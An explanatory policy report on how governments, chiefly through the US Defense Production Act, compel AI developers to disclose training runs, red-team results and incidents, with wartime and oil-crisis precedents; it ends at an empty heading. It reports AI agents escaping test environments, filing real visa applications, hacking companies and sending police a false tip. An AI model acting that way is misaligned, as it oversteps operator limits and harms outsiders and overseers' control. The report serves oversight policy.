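# Government powers to compel technical disclosure from AI developers, and their record

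## What governments want to know from AI developers, and how they can demand it

Compelled technical disclosure occurs when a government requires a private firm to hand over technical information it would rather keep private, such as how much it can produce, how its product works, or what went wrong in testing. Governments required this of manufacturers and oil companies long before they required it of AI developers, mostly under laws written for war, emergencies or maintaining the defense industry. The main such law in the United States is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct, fund and question industry for national defense. Since 2023, the US government has also sought information from the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

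Officials want to question AI developers because, as *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) observes, developers often understand what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against its misuse can prepare. Its example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in spring 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic knew of the danger before outsiders did, and chose which companies would get early access.

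### The information at issue

Much of the current list goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report three kinds of information, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI: the training of their models and its security, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and red-team results. The order also covered owners of large computing clusters. The federal government began to focus on incidents later, in 2026.

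A training run is the computation that produces a model. Engineers measure it by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. A government that knows about a planned run has months of warning that a stronger model is coming, and learning of a completed run confirms that the model exists. Firms guard this information because the size, timing and recipe of a run would reveal their plans to competitors. Runs take place on computing clusters, which are very large sets of linked chips. Governments want to know where the clusters are because nobody can train a frontier model without one, but owners worry that disclosing the locations would help rivals and saboteurs.

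Red-team results are findings from deliberate attempts to make a model do dangerous things or to get past its safeguards. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies voluntarily committed to such tests for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, such as biology and cyber. A government can use a bad result to see which defenses to strengthen, but the result is also a liability for the firm, and a detailed one may give readers instructions for repeating the attack.

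Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A government therefore wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them. The developer has reason to be reluctant to answer fully, because a complete description of its defenses would help a thief.

Governments want developers to report incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. In 2026 an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses this case alongside voluntary federal guidance from October 2026, which defines a "control incident" as one where an AI agent takes significant uninstructed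 actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident without becoming one. Officials want these reports because many of them together can show which safeguards keep failing. But a candid report also records what engineers knew and when, which Hoefer notes could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

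The list of required disclosures may grow. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed also requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Ways of demanding it

An invented developer, Larkfield, will help distinguish the forms of compulsion. In March, Larkfield starts a training run on 100,000 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the training compute comes to roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone who knows the cluster and the dates can make that estimate without further details of the run. In July, Larkfield's red team removes the finished model's safeguards and tells it to attack a simulated electricity company. In three out of ten attempts, the model reaches the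 grid controls without human help. Larkfield plans to release the model in September.

Suppose first that an agency runs a one-off survey, sending every AI developer the same mandatory questionnaire in May with answers due in a month. Larkfield would list its chips, suppliers and current training run, and officials could compare its answers with those of its competitors. The answers would not cover the grid attack, which had not happened yet, and Larkfield would have no duty to report again in July. The Commerce Department's industrial base surveys under section 705 of the DPA are usually of this type.

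A special report is a written answer to specific questions that an agency sends to a named firm. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has long been able to order such reports. Larkfield's staff would have to write a new document, and its value would depend heavily on the question. An official who asked in August for all tests of offensive cyber capability would get the three-in-ten result, but one who asked about risks to consumers might not.

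A standing reporting duty requires the firm to report at fixed intervals or whenever a stated event occurs, without waiting for a government request. What the government learns therefore depends mostly on how the law defines the trigger. A rule covering training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would require a filing about Larkfield's run. The grid attack would go unreported under a rule covering control incidents, because the model did what the red team told it to do, and under a rule requiring actual harm, because the grid was a simulation. In a real case described in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California officials said that the event fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold.

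When the deadline starts also matters. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of the problem in early October. A deadline that started at discovery would not have shortened most of that delay, which came before discovery.

A record-keeping duty requires a firm to create and preserve records but not to send them to anyone. Larkfield would store logs of all ten attempts, including the seven failures, and the government would receive nothing at first. The duty helps later, because the logs still exist when an investigator asks for them. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs and preserved evidence, but no company is legally required to follow it.

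Governments can use subpoenas and inspections to obtain information a firm already has. A subpoena orders a person or company to produce documents or give testimony, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. An agency could subpoena Larkfield's raw logs, the messages in which engineers argued about the July result, and sworn testimony from the head of the red team. Those messages may be franker than a special report, since the engineers weren't writing for a regulator, but the investigator must know or suspect enough to ask for them. In an inspection, officials visit the firm, where they might count the chips or check that Larkfield really stores its weights behind the protections it has described. A single statute can authorize several of these kinds of demand. Section 705, for example, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

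A government can also make a formally voluntary request backed by a threat. An official might telephone Larkfield in August, say that the government would welcome its cyber results before the release, and mention that colleagues are drafting a mandatory rule. Larkfield would probably send something, perhaps a summary with the three-in-ten figure and an offer of a briefing, but it would choose what to leave out, and no statute would define a complete answer. Firms still have reasons to cooperate. Ball and Frazier argue that developers who cooperate voluntarily have the best chance of avoiding a binding regime, and that no developer wants the headlines it would get if it skipped federal testing and cyberattacks followed.

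### Who receives it, and what they receive

Disclosure to the government differs from disclosure to the public. Larkfield could give an agency its full red-team report, including every step of the attack, and publish nothing. It could also publish a paragraph on the model's "significant cyber capability" and give the agency nothing more. Much of the full report would be confidential business information, which covers trade secrets and other information whose release would harm the firm that supplied it. A firm may be more willing to share such material if the agency credibly promises to keep it secret, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the firm's account or the government's response.

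Disclosure arrangements have often served either the government or the public, but not both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing of the models. The report also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

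Late disclosure to a government and late disclosure to the public would need different remedies. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) treats both delays as signs of the same regulatory gap, but a duty to report confidentially to governments would have covered only the Australian case, because the public would still not have learned about Gemini.

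The other distinction is between giving the government information about a model and handing over or changing the model itself. From Larkfield's report, officials would learn that the model reached the grid controls in three attempts out of ten. With access to the model, government testers could repeat the experiment and try attacks that Larkfield's team never thought of. A copy of the weights would let the government run the model on its own machines. An order to retrain the model or withhold it from sale goes further, since a firm that has filed a report can still release its product. The Congressional Research Service mentions one such step, the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

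An official could argue that a power to demand records covers a model's weights, since weights are numbers in a file. Ball and Frazier doubt that this would work under the Defense Production Act. They read the act's information power as a means of finding weak points in supply chains, through testimony or the inspection of books, records and property, and conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the act. They favor a voluntary scheme, so their reading is not neutral, but it does rest on how the power is ordinarily used.

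### US law in early December 2026

No general federal statute required frontier developers to report training runs, red-team results or incidents, and President Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) described three serious proposals for frontier models, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and SAFE would also place government evaluators inside the companies. None was law, and SAFE was still a discussion draft.

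The federal framework was voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

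The White House took a harder tone on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that companies must report incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Their statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), names no penalty. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned one of its vice chairs to build a reporting system but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Those pledges were voluntary too, and they set no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*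 (Stan, 2026).

Binding duties came from US states and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois had enacted the three frontier AI laws examined in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The New York and Illinois laws would not take effect until the start of 2027. The European Union already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, which had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

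## Compelled reporting in the world wars and the oil crisis

When war or an embargo forced federal officials to allocate steel or gasoline, they often found that they did not know how much there was, so they required firms to report it. Some of these collections ended with the emergency, and others continued for decades. Most of the cases, but not all, fit the explanation that emergency collection lasts only when Congress later gives it a permanent statute.

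The precedent for compelled reporting dates from the First World War. The National Defense Act of 1916 required the Secretary of War to list every private plant that could make arms or ammunition and to find out what each could produce. Once the United States had entered the war, accountants from the Federal Trade Commission examined firms' costs so that other officials could fix prices, and separate administrations ran food and fuel. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the Second World War, notes that no agency of the 1940s had such independent control over a single commodity. The wartime bodies had all closed by the end of 1920, but the Federal Trade Commission kept its power to order reports because that power came from its founding statute of 1914.

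### Wartime questionnaires

The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942, decided which factories got scarce materials. At first it relied on priority ratings that put military orders ahead of others. A rating helped a firm buy copper but gave the board no record of how the firm used it. Time magazine reported in 1942 that the board still did not know what had become of the materials it had been rationing.

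The board's remedy was the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer filled in a very large form every quarter, showing what it had used in the last quarter and what it would need in the next. Officials added up the reported needs, compared the total with the supply, and told each plant how much it could buy, allowing for the stock it already had. The plan began as an experiment in December 1941 and became compulsory in October 1942 for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors. Contractors needed the authorization to get their metal, which gave them a practical reason to file, apart from any penalty, and an equally good reason to exaggerate their needs.

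The forms revealed large excess inventories, according to *Full Tide of War*. But some large industrialists and the Army's supply command thought the plan unworkable, and the board replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in July 1943. The board now allotted steel, copper and aluminum in bulk to the Army, the Navy and other big buyers, which divided the metal among their contractors. Most information about needs also came through those buyers, so the most ambitious questionnaire of the war was compulsory for less than a year.

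A shipyard with plenty of steel could still be waiting for valves, so an order of February 1943 imposed further reporting on makers of parts. Makers of the less critical parts had to report their capacity, orders and shipments. Makers of scarcer parts also had to submit delivery schedules for approval, and customers needed permission even to order the scarcest parts. In June the board added a voluntary scheme that traced each part to the ship or tank it was meant for. It made the scheme's forms compulsory in September, then simplified the whole procedure in February 1944 because the paperwork and delay had made it unworkable.

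By June 1943, the War Production Board needed a catalogue to keep track of its own forms. That month's issue, *Priorities* (1943), ran to at least 82 pages and included a separate list of obsolete forms. Congress had already responded to the volume of paperwork in December 1942 with the *Federal Reports Act of 1942*, which declared that agencies should gather information with as little burden on business as possible and stop duplicating one another's questionnaires. The act's limit on federal forms outlasted the wartime forms and caused problems for energy officials in the 1970s.

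In return for their reports, firms got useful statistics as well as materials. The board and the Census Bureau published figures on production, shipments and inventories in a series called *Facts for Industry*. According to UNT Libraries' catalogue of federal documents, the series covered products for which the board required reports. The Census Bureau was able to continue it after the war because it was a permanent agency whose own statutory powers predated the emergency.

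### The powers behind the forms

The *Second War Powers Act, 1942* let the President demand information and reports from any person, make firms keep records, inspect their books and premises, and subpoena witnesses, wherever he needed this to run the system of priorities and allocations. Willful refusal was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Witnesses could not refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves, but an individual who claimed this privilege and then had to testify gained immunity from prosecution over the matter.

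The act also protected information that firms handed over under these investigative powers. If a firm asked for confidential treatment, officials could not publish the information unless the President decided that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. An official who broke this rule committed a felony punishable by up to two years in prison, twice the maximum for a manager who refused to answer.

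Title XIII of the act let designated agencies inspect the plants and audit the books of anyone who had taken a defense contract or subcontract since September 1939. In *Executive Order 9127*, Roosevelt (1942) named the agencies and explained that the aim was to prevent unreasonable profits, waste and rising prices. The audits were therefore mainly financial. A government accountant might come across a secret process during an audit, but learning the process was not the purpose.

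The powers over prices reached much further into ordinary business. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 covered landlords and anyone who dealt in any commodity, including grocers. Section 202, printed with later amendments in the Office of Price Administration's *Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 and Stabilization Act of 1942* (1944), let the Price Administrator require them to answer questions under oath, keep records, file reports and open their stocks to inspection. A materially false report could bring a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. The record-keeping duty led to *Shapiro v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 1948 decision on self-incrimination and required records.

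Most of these agencies and powers ended soon after the war. The War Production Board's functions passed through two short-lived successors, and the Commerce Department was liquidating what remained by 1947, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The same year, Congress repealed a title of the Second War Powers Act that had let agencies use Commerce Department records for war purposes. Price control also ended, and the U.S. Code (1997) lists its reporting power as terminated. None of these had a permanent statute, which is consistent with the claim.

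The audit power is harder to explain in this way. Congress had left Title XIII out of the list of provisions that would expire at the end of 1944. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Inspection and Audit of War Contractors*, it did not lapse until six months after the end of the national emergency proclaimed in December 1950, during the Korean War. Nobody formally ended that emergency until September 1978, so the wartime audit power remained law until 1979. A power can remain in law without officials using it, so this is better evidence about how long powers last than about how long officials keep collecting information.

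Congress later reused the general information clause's 1942 list of reports, records and inspections almost word for word in section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Congress passed the DPA as a temporary law but has kept renewing it, so section 705 has in effect been permanent.

### Rubber and penicillin

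Officials can learn from reports to the government what an industry can produce, but the synthetic rubber and penicillin programs needed companies to share their production methods with each other. The government got them to do so mainly through agreements, backed by money and legal pressure.

Japan's advance cut off more than 90 percent of US imports of crude rubber. American companies knew how to make substitutes, but the patents and know-how were split among several of them. The government had started to organize production before Pearl Harbor. In May 1941, the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal corporation, contracted with the four major rubber companies for plants that could make 40,000 tons a year (Hucks 1947). Planned capacity rose to 805,000 tons in the first half of 1942.

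On December 19, 1941, the patent owners pooled their synthetic-rubber patents in Rubber Reserve. The agreement was voluntary in form, but Time gave much of the credit for it to "nudges from the Department of Justice". PSLC, a teaching site on polymer science, lists Standard Oil, Goodyear, B. F. Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber as participants in the accompanying exchange of information. In March 1942, Standard Oil settled an antitrust case over its dealings with the German chemical company IG Farben and agreed to license its synthetic-rubber patents without royalties for the rest of the war.

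In return, each company could use its rivals' processes, and the government paid for most of the plants, which the companies ran under contract. The companies took on little of the risk that the industry would be worthless once natural rubber was available again.

The firms shared results with one another, but not every government office could see them. Under the agreement with the four large rubber companies, only Rubber Reserve could release information about the processes, and the War Production Board's rubber branch needed six weeks to get it. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, cited this delay as an example of poor administration, along with the US government's failure to obtain information that the Soviet government had offered to share about its methods. The committee also recommended a new plant to make butadiene, a main ingredient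 of synthetic rubber, from grain, but left the choice of process until officials knew more.

The penicillin program began with less money and looser commitments to share research. In late 1941 the federal Committee on Medical Research brought together Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, among the few American firms with relevant experience. Each firm would carry on its own research and keep the committee informed, and the committee could share a firm's findings with the others if that firm gave permission. Much of the most useful knowledge came from the government instead. An Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch making, greatly increased the mold's penicillin yield. The laboratory taught the method to the companies, and the government later held the US patents on it.

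In 1943 the War Production Board took over the penicillin program and chose 21 companies to make the drug. They got priority for building materials, and some got government-financed plants. The board used its compulsory powers mostly to control who could receive penicillin, and companies could still keep their own improvements secret. Output nevertheless rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

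Companies that exchanged methods also risked antitrust prosecution. A statute of June 1942 let the board's chairman certify that a joint action was necessary for the war, which protected the participants. Oil industry committees were already helping the federal Petroleum Coordinator survey wells, refineries and pipelines under terms agreed with the Justice Department. The Coordinator also recruited his deputy from the industry, and federal officials continued to depend on oil companies for information about oil.

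### Checking the oil companies' figures

In October 1973 Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States. Prices rose sharply, drivers queued for gasoline, and many in Congress suspected that the companies were holding back supplies. Officials could not easily test this suspicion. The industry's trade associations produced the standard national estimates of reserves, meaning the oil and gas that companies could still profitably extract from known fields, as well as the most up-to-date figures on stocks and imports. The government generally lacked the field-by-field data it needed to check the totals.

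Agencies that did see some of the underlying data often failed to keep it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) returned most of the supporting data on gas reserves to the companies. Gas companies also briefed SEC staff orally, and the staff kept no record of the specifics. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas sold across state lines, had tried to make independent estimates, but in two years its teams of engineers and geologists covered some 200 of about 6,400 gas fields. The practical alternative was to make the companies supply the numbers under penalty and let officials inspect the records behind them.

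In 1974, Congress passed two laws compelling disclosure of energy information. The Federal Energy Administration Act, passed in May, created a temporary agency to manage the oil shortage. Anyone who supplied energy, or used it in large amounts, had to give the agency information and periodic reports. Its administrator could order written answers under oath, issue subpoenas, and send inspectors to measure stocks and copy records. The Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act, passed in June, required the administrator to collect the information needed for energy policy, rather than just allowing it. It defined "energy information" broadly, to include fuel reserves, costs, prices and corporate structure.

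The new agency was due to close in mid-1976. Congress extended its life and added an office for energy statistics, then in 1977 moved the work to a permanent body within the new Department of Energy, the Energy Information Administration (EIA). The EIA inherited the 1974 powers to compel reporting. By the late 1970s, reporting requirements that began as a response to an embargo had no end date, and the program had a staff of statisticians and a regular publication schedule.

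### Two challenges in court

Gas producers won the first big case but lost on the question of authority. In April 1974 the Federal Power Commission proposed an annual questionnaire, Form 40, that would require large producers to report their reserves by field and reservoir. More than 60 producers objected in writing that they did not keep records by reservoir and that creating them would be very expensive. The commission adopted the form by three votes to two, but GAO, which then reviewed such forms under the law that grew out of the Federal Reports Act, withheld approval. GAO gave temporary approval in August 1975, after the commission exempted smaller producers, but still had doubts about duplication, burden and need.

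The producers argued that the commission regulated only interstate gas and so could not ask about gas that stayed within one state. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Union Oil Co. of California v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Although the commission's power to set rates was narrow, Congress had given it wide authority to gather any data that would rationally help it set them, and the interstate and intrastate markets competed for the same gas.

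The court set the orders aside anyway. The record contained only the commission's own word that the data were available and that it needed them. The court also found the commission's rule on public disclosure arbitrary. The rule would have put total reserves in public files and kept the detailed data confidential only "until further ordered". While the case was pending, the commission could demand data only in the form producers already held, and had to keep those data secret.

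The oil companies' later challenge failed completely. EIA had ordered 27 energy companies to file Form EIA-28, an annual report on their finances and operations, and eight of them sued. They argued that EIA could not make them create the data, and that the questions were really meant to help the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission with antitrust cases. Both agencies had suggested questions, and EIA had adopted many of them. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, Judge Stapleton (1979) saw nothing improper in this, because energy planners needed to understand competition in the energy industry.

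The Third Circuit appeals court agreed in *Shell Oil Company v. the Department of Energy* (1980). Congress had ordered EIA to design a standardized financial report that would show, among other things, revenues, profits, investments and the industry's competitive structure. The companies could not identify any question that had no value for energy planning. The judges also let EIA share the answers with the antitrust agencies, relying on the emergency act of 1974 and its 1976 amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1981. Justice Powell, dissenting in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), pointed out that the companies had to answer 7,200 individual requests, and he objected to what could be done with the data afterward, including releasing it to Congress.

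The power commission had a broad investigative statute and had to justify Form 40 largely on its own. EIA could cite a provision in which Congress had asked for almost exactly the report it was collecting. That probably explains why EIA won and the commission lost, though the commission might also have won if it had documented the cost of its form and its need for the answers.

The commission's experience also shows that permanent authority does not guarantee that a collection will continue. Its power to investigate came from the Natural Gas Act of 1938 and had no expiry date. It collected reserve data for 1976, but GAO reported that the program had since been suspended and would be cancelled once EIA's broader program was fully running. EIA's collections lasted longer. In 1994, the Department of Energy refused to excuse Pierce Oil, a small company in Price, Utah, from a monthly sales report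 that had grown out of the oil shortages. In 2024, EIA used the fifty-year-old Federal Energy Administration Act to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, though a lawsuit soon stopped the survey.

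## The Defense Production Act's power to demand information, and the surveys made under it

Federal officials use section 705 of the DPA mainly to survey whole industries about what they can make, who supplies them and where they are weak. Officials can use the power on almost anyone without a declared emergency, and it lets them demand documents, take sworn testimony and visit premises. The penalties for refusing are small for a large company. The power also depends on a law that Congress has often renewed for short periods, and as of early December 2026 that law was due to expire on December 11.

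### Whom the President can ask, and why

Under the U.S. Code, the President may obtain information from "any person" when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the surveys, defines "person" in its regulations to include companies, individuals, labor unions, universities, charities, state and local governments, and other federal agencies. A nonprofit AI laboratory would have to answer just as Larkfield would.

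The President can require written reports, make people keep records, inspect their books and property, and take testimony under oath. BIS could therefore follow up a doubtful survey answer by visiting a factory or questioning its manager, although its published rules deal almost entirely with questionnaires. Anyone who receives a subpoena has a statutory right to a lawyer and to make a record of the testimony.

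The main limit on section 705 is that the information requested has to help officials carry out the DPA, so the section's reach depends on what the rest of the act allows. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the government move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Title III lets it expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains section 705 itself, along with definitions and rules for voluntary agreements among companies. An official can easily justify asking how many castings a foundry can pour each month, because the government might need to put a Navy order first or pay for a second furnace. A question about a chatbot's political opinions would be much harder to connect to the act.

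Section 705 also lets agencies compel answers for industry studies, even when officials have no particular order or subsidy in mind. These studies assess whether American industry could support the national defense. BIS's regulations add that they should lead to recommendations for making particular industries more competitive internationally.

The act also defines national defense broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Congress added some emergency preparedness activities in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in 2003. Each addition gave officials more programs to administer under the act, and so more reasons to ask for information.

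Section 705 lets officials send a questionnaire without the findings that Title I requires for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. For that, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption. President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to collecting information in peacetime, but peacetime studies continued, including the Commerce Department's 1994 assessment of the AI industry.

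### From a policy question to a published study

Section 705 gives the President the power to demand information, and the President has delegated it. BIS traces its authority to Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and its survey rules are in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS surveys have covered subjects including counterfeit electronics, telecommunications networks, the space industry, and mature-node chips, which are made with older processes.

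A survey often begins when another agency has a supply problem. In November 2026, for example, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, joined BIS in announcing a survey on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The survey had about 500 recipients, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. Officials wanted to know which costs and delays in qualifying parts for military use were discouraging manufacturers.

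Before sending a survey, BIS must settle its scope and purpose, and check that both fit the DPA and that neither the government nor another authoritative source already has adequate data. The Paperwork Reduction Act, the modern successor to the wartime law against duplicate questionnaires, also applies. A typical survey's cover page therefore carries a control number from the White House budget office, an expiry date and an estimate of how long the form takes to complete.

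BIS then sends a letter explaining the survey's aims, how the results will help the government, and how BIS will treat confidential answers. The letter goes to organizations that the government has already identified as suppliers or customers of the industry, so officials need some knowledge of a supply chain before they can survey it. A subcontractor unknown to the government will not get a letter, but other firms may name it in their answers, because most surveys ask firms to list their suppliers.

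The questionnaire itself is electronic, and BIS writes a new one for each study. Most ask about:

- facilities, equipment and operations
- products, suppliers and customers
- employment, sales and financial statements
- research and development
- the organization's difficulties and its outlook

BIS decides whether a company should answer for the whole corporation, a division or a single site. A facility, as BIS defines it, can be as small as one floor of a building. Answers under these headings would give officials a good picture of who makes what, but none of the headings covers how a product behaved under test. Under BIS's rules, the list is only an example and does not limit what a survey may contain. To learn about Larkfield's simulated attack on the grid, officials would have to write a question about it.

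BIS could insist on a precise answer. A company that gives only totals when BIS has asked for details has not complied. Suppose BIS asks Larkfield for the number of chips at each of its sites. "About 100,000 across all our facilities" would be inadequate even if true. A list of every chip the company has ever bought would include too much, since BIS wants only what the question covers.

Companies also cannot refuse to answer because of a private secrecy agreement. Larkfield might have promised a cloud provider not to reveal where it rents computing power, or a chip supplier not to disclose prices, but the regulations would still require it to answer. A compulsory survey is therefore useful even when firms are willing to talk, because sharing a partner's information voluntarily might breach a contract.

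BIS can excuse some recipients:

- organizations with no physical presence in the United States
- those with no connection to the subject of the survey
- those that closed more than a year before receiving it
- those that have been in business for less than a year
- those for which answering would be impractical or would take too much time

The exemption for new businesses suits AI less well than it suits a small machine shop with no accounts to report yet, because a well-funded laboratory can rent a large cluster within months of its founding. BIS can refuse the exemption, so this is a weakness only if officials grant it routinely. The exemption for organizations outside the country is a bigger obstacle to comparing American developers with foreign ones.

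The letter sets the deadline. BIS will usually extend it by no more than two weeks at a time, and only for a recipient that is making reasonable progress. The existing deadline still applies while a request for an extension is pending, so a company should keep working on its answers. An authorized company official then certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. If BIS finds gaps, it can send the form back with a new deadline.

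BIS treats everything it receives as confidential, and its analysts use the answers to write a study of the industry. The notice accompanying its survey of drug ingredients told recipients that their individual responses would not affect their eligibility for government funding, and described any forecasts as speculative and for statistical use only. Such assurances weaken the incentive to exaggerate that the War Production Board's forms had created, but a company may still overstate its difficulties if it expects the study to influence subsidies or trade policy for its whole industry.

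Surveys also limit how current the information can be, because BIS must design the questions, clear them, wait for answers and follow up on late ones. This delay is tolerable for a study of foundries, whose capacity changes slowly, but Larkfield could have released its model before analysts had finished reading the industry's answers. BIS later proposed a standing reporting duty for AI developers under the same section.

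### What BIS can do about a refusal

If a company ignores a survey, BIS can subpoena the same information, but the company faces no automatic fine. If it ignores the subpoena too, the government can ask a federal district court where the company is based or does business to order it to complete the survey. The judge can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Each step takes time, and a company that objects to the survey can argue its case before the judge.

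Anyone who willfully fails to comply can also be prosecuted and, if convicted, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. To prove willfulness, the government must show more than lateness or carelessness. BIS cannot impose the fine itself, and the regulations provide no daily penalty for continued delay.

The Second War Powers Act set the same maximum fine of $10,000 in 1942, when that sum bought roughly twenty times as much as it does now. For Larkfield, the fine would be less than the price of one of its 100,000 chips. The prison term is a stronger threat because it falls on people, so an executive who knowingly ignores a survey to protect the employer's secrets risks a criminal record.

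Companies may also have reasons to answer that are unrelated to section 705. BIS runs the export control system, for instance, and a chipmaker that needs its permission to sell abroad would be unwise to refuse its questionnaire. The department has also sought information without compulsion, as in its 2021 request to chip companies. The small fine therefore does not show that firms can safely refuse, but it does mean the government would have to rely mostly on courts and its other dealings with a company that refused in order to protect its secrets.

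### A temporary law, renewed more than fifty times

The Congressional Research Service counted at least 53 reauthorizations of the DPA between 1950 and August 2026, or about one every 17 months. Some extensions lasted five years and others about one. In the past 40 years Congress has let the act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first lapse covered the whole Gulf War.

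The most recent extension lasted only about ten weeks, moving the act's expiration from September 30, 2026, to December 11. The new date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the draft text of a stopgap spending bill. Trump signed the stopgap, H.R. 6500, on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a summary by the trade association ASA, lists the DPA among the laws it extended.

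Section 705 was therefore still in force on December 5, six days before it was due to expire. Government funding was also due to run out on December 11, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap. The administration had suggested funding the government until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A few days later lawmakers were hopeful of a deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*. To extend the DPA as well, Congress would have to include a new expiry date for the act in the funding deal, as it did in September, or pass one separately.

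The effect of a lapse on section 705 is less clear. The section gives the President its powers while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, those words would let BIS finish a survey up to two years after the rest of the act had expired. But a note in the Code refers readers to the act's general expiry clause for section 705's own termination date. A company could argue that an expired section cannot extend its own powers. The government could answer that this reading would make the two extra years meaningless.

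The argument could matter for the additive manufacturing survey, which officials announced on November 16, 25 days before the act was due to expire. If Congress missed the deadline, a manufacturer with an unfinished form would have a plausible reason to put it aside, and BIS would have to decide whether to test the two-year clause in court. Most companies would probably wait, since Congress has always revived the act.

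The uncertainty is awkward for a government that has described the DPA as a safeguard against dangerous AI. In September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported Trump's claim that the act and other national security laws already gave the government the power it needed to rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tested these tools against frontier models. An official could easily send a single questionnaire under an expiring power, but a duty to report every new training run would be hard to maintain if its legal basis might lapse every few months.

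### The proposed rewrite

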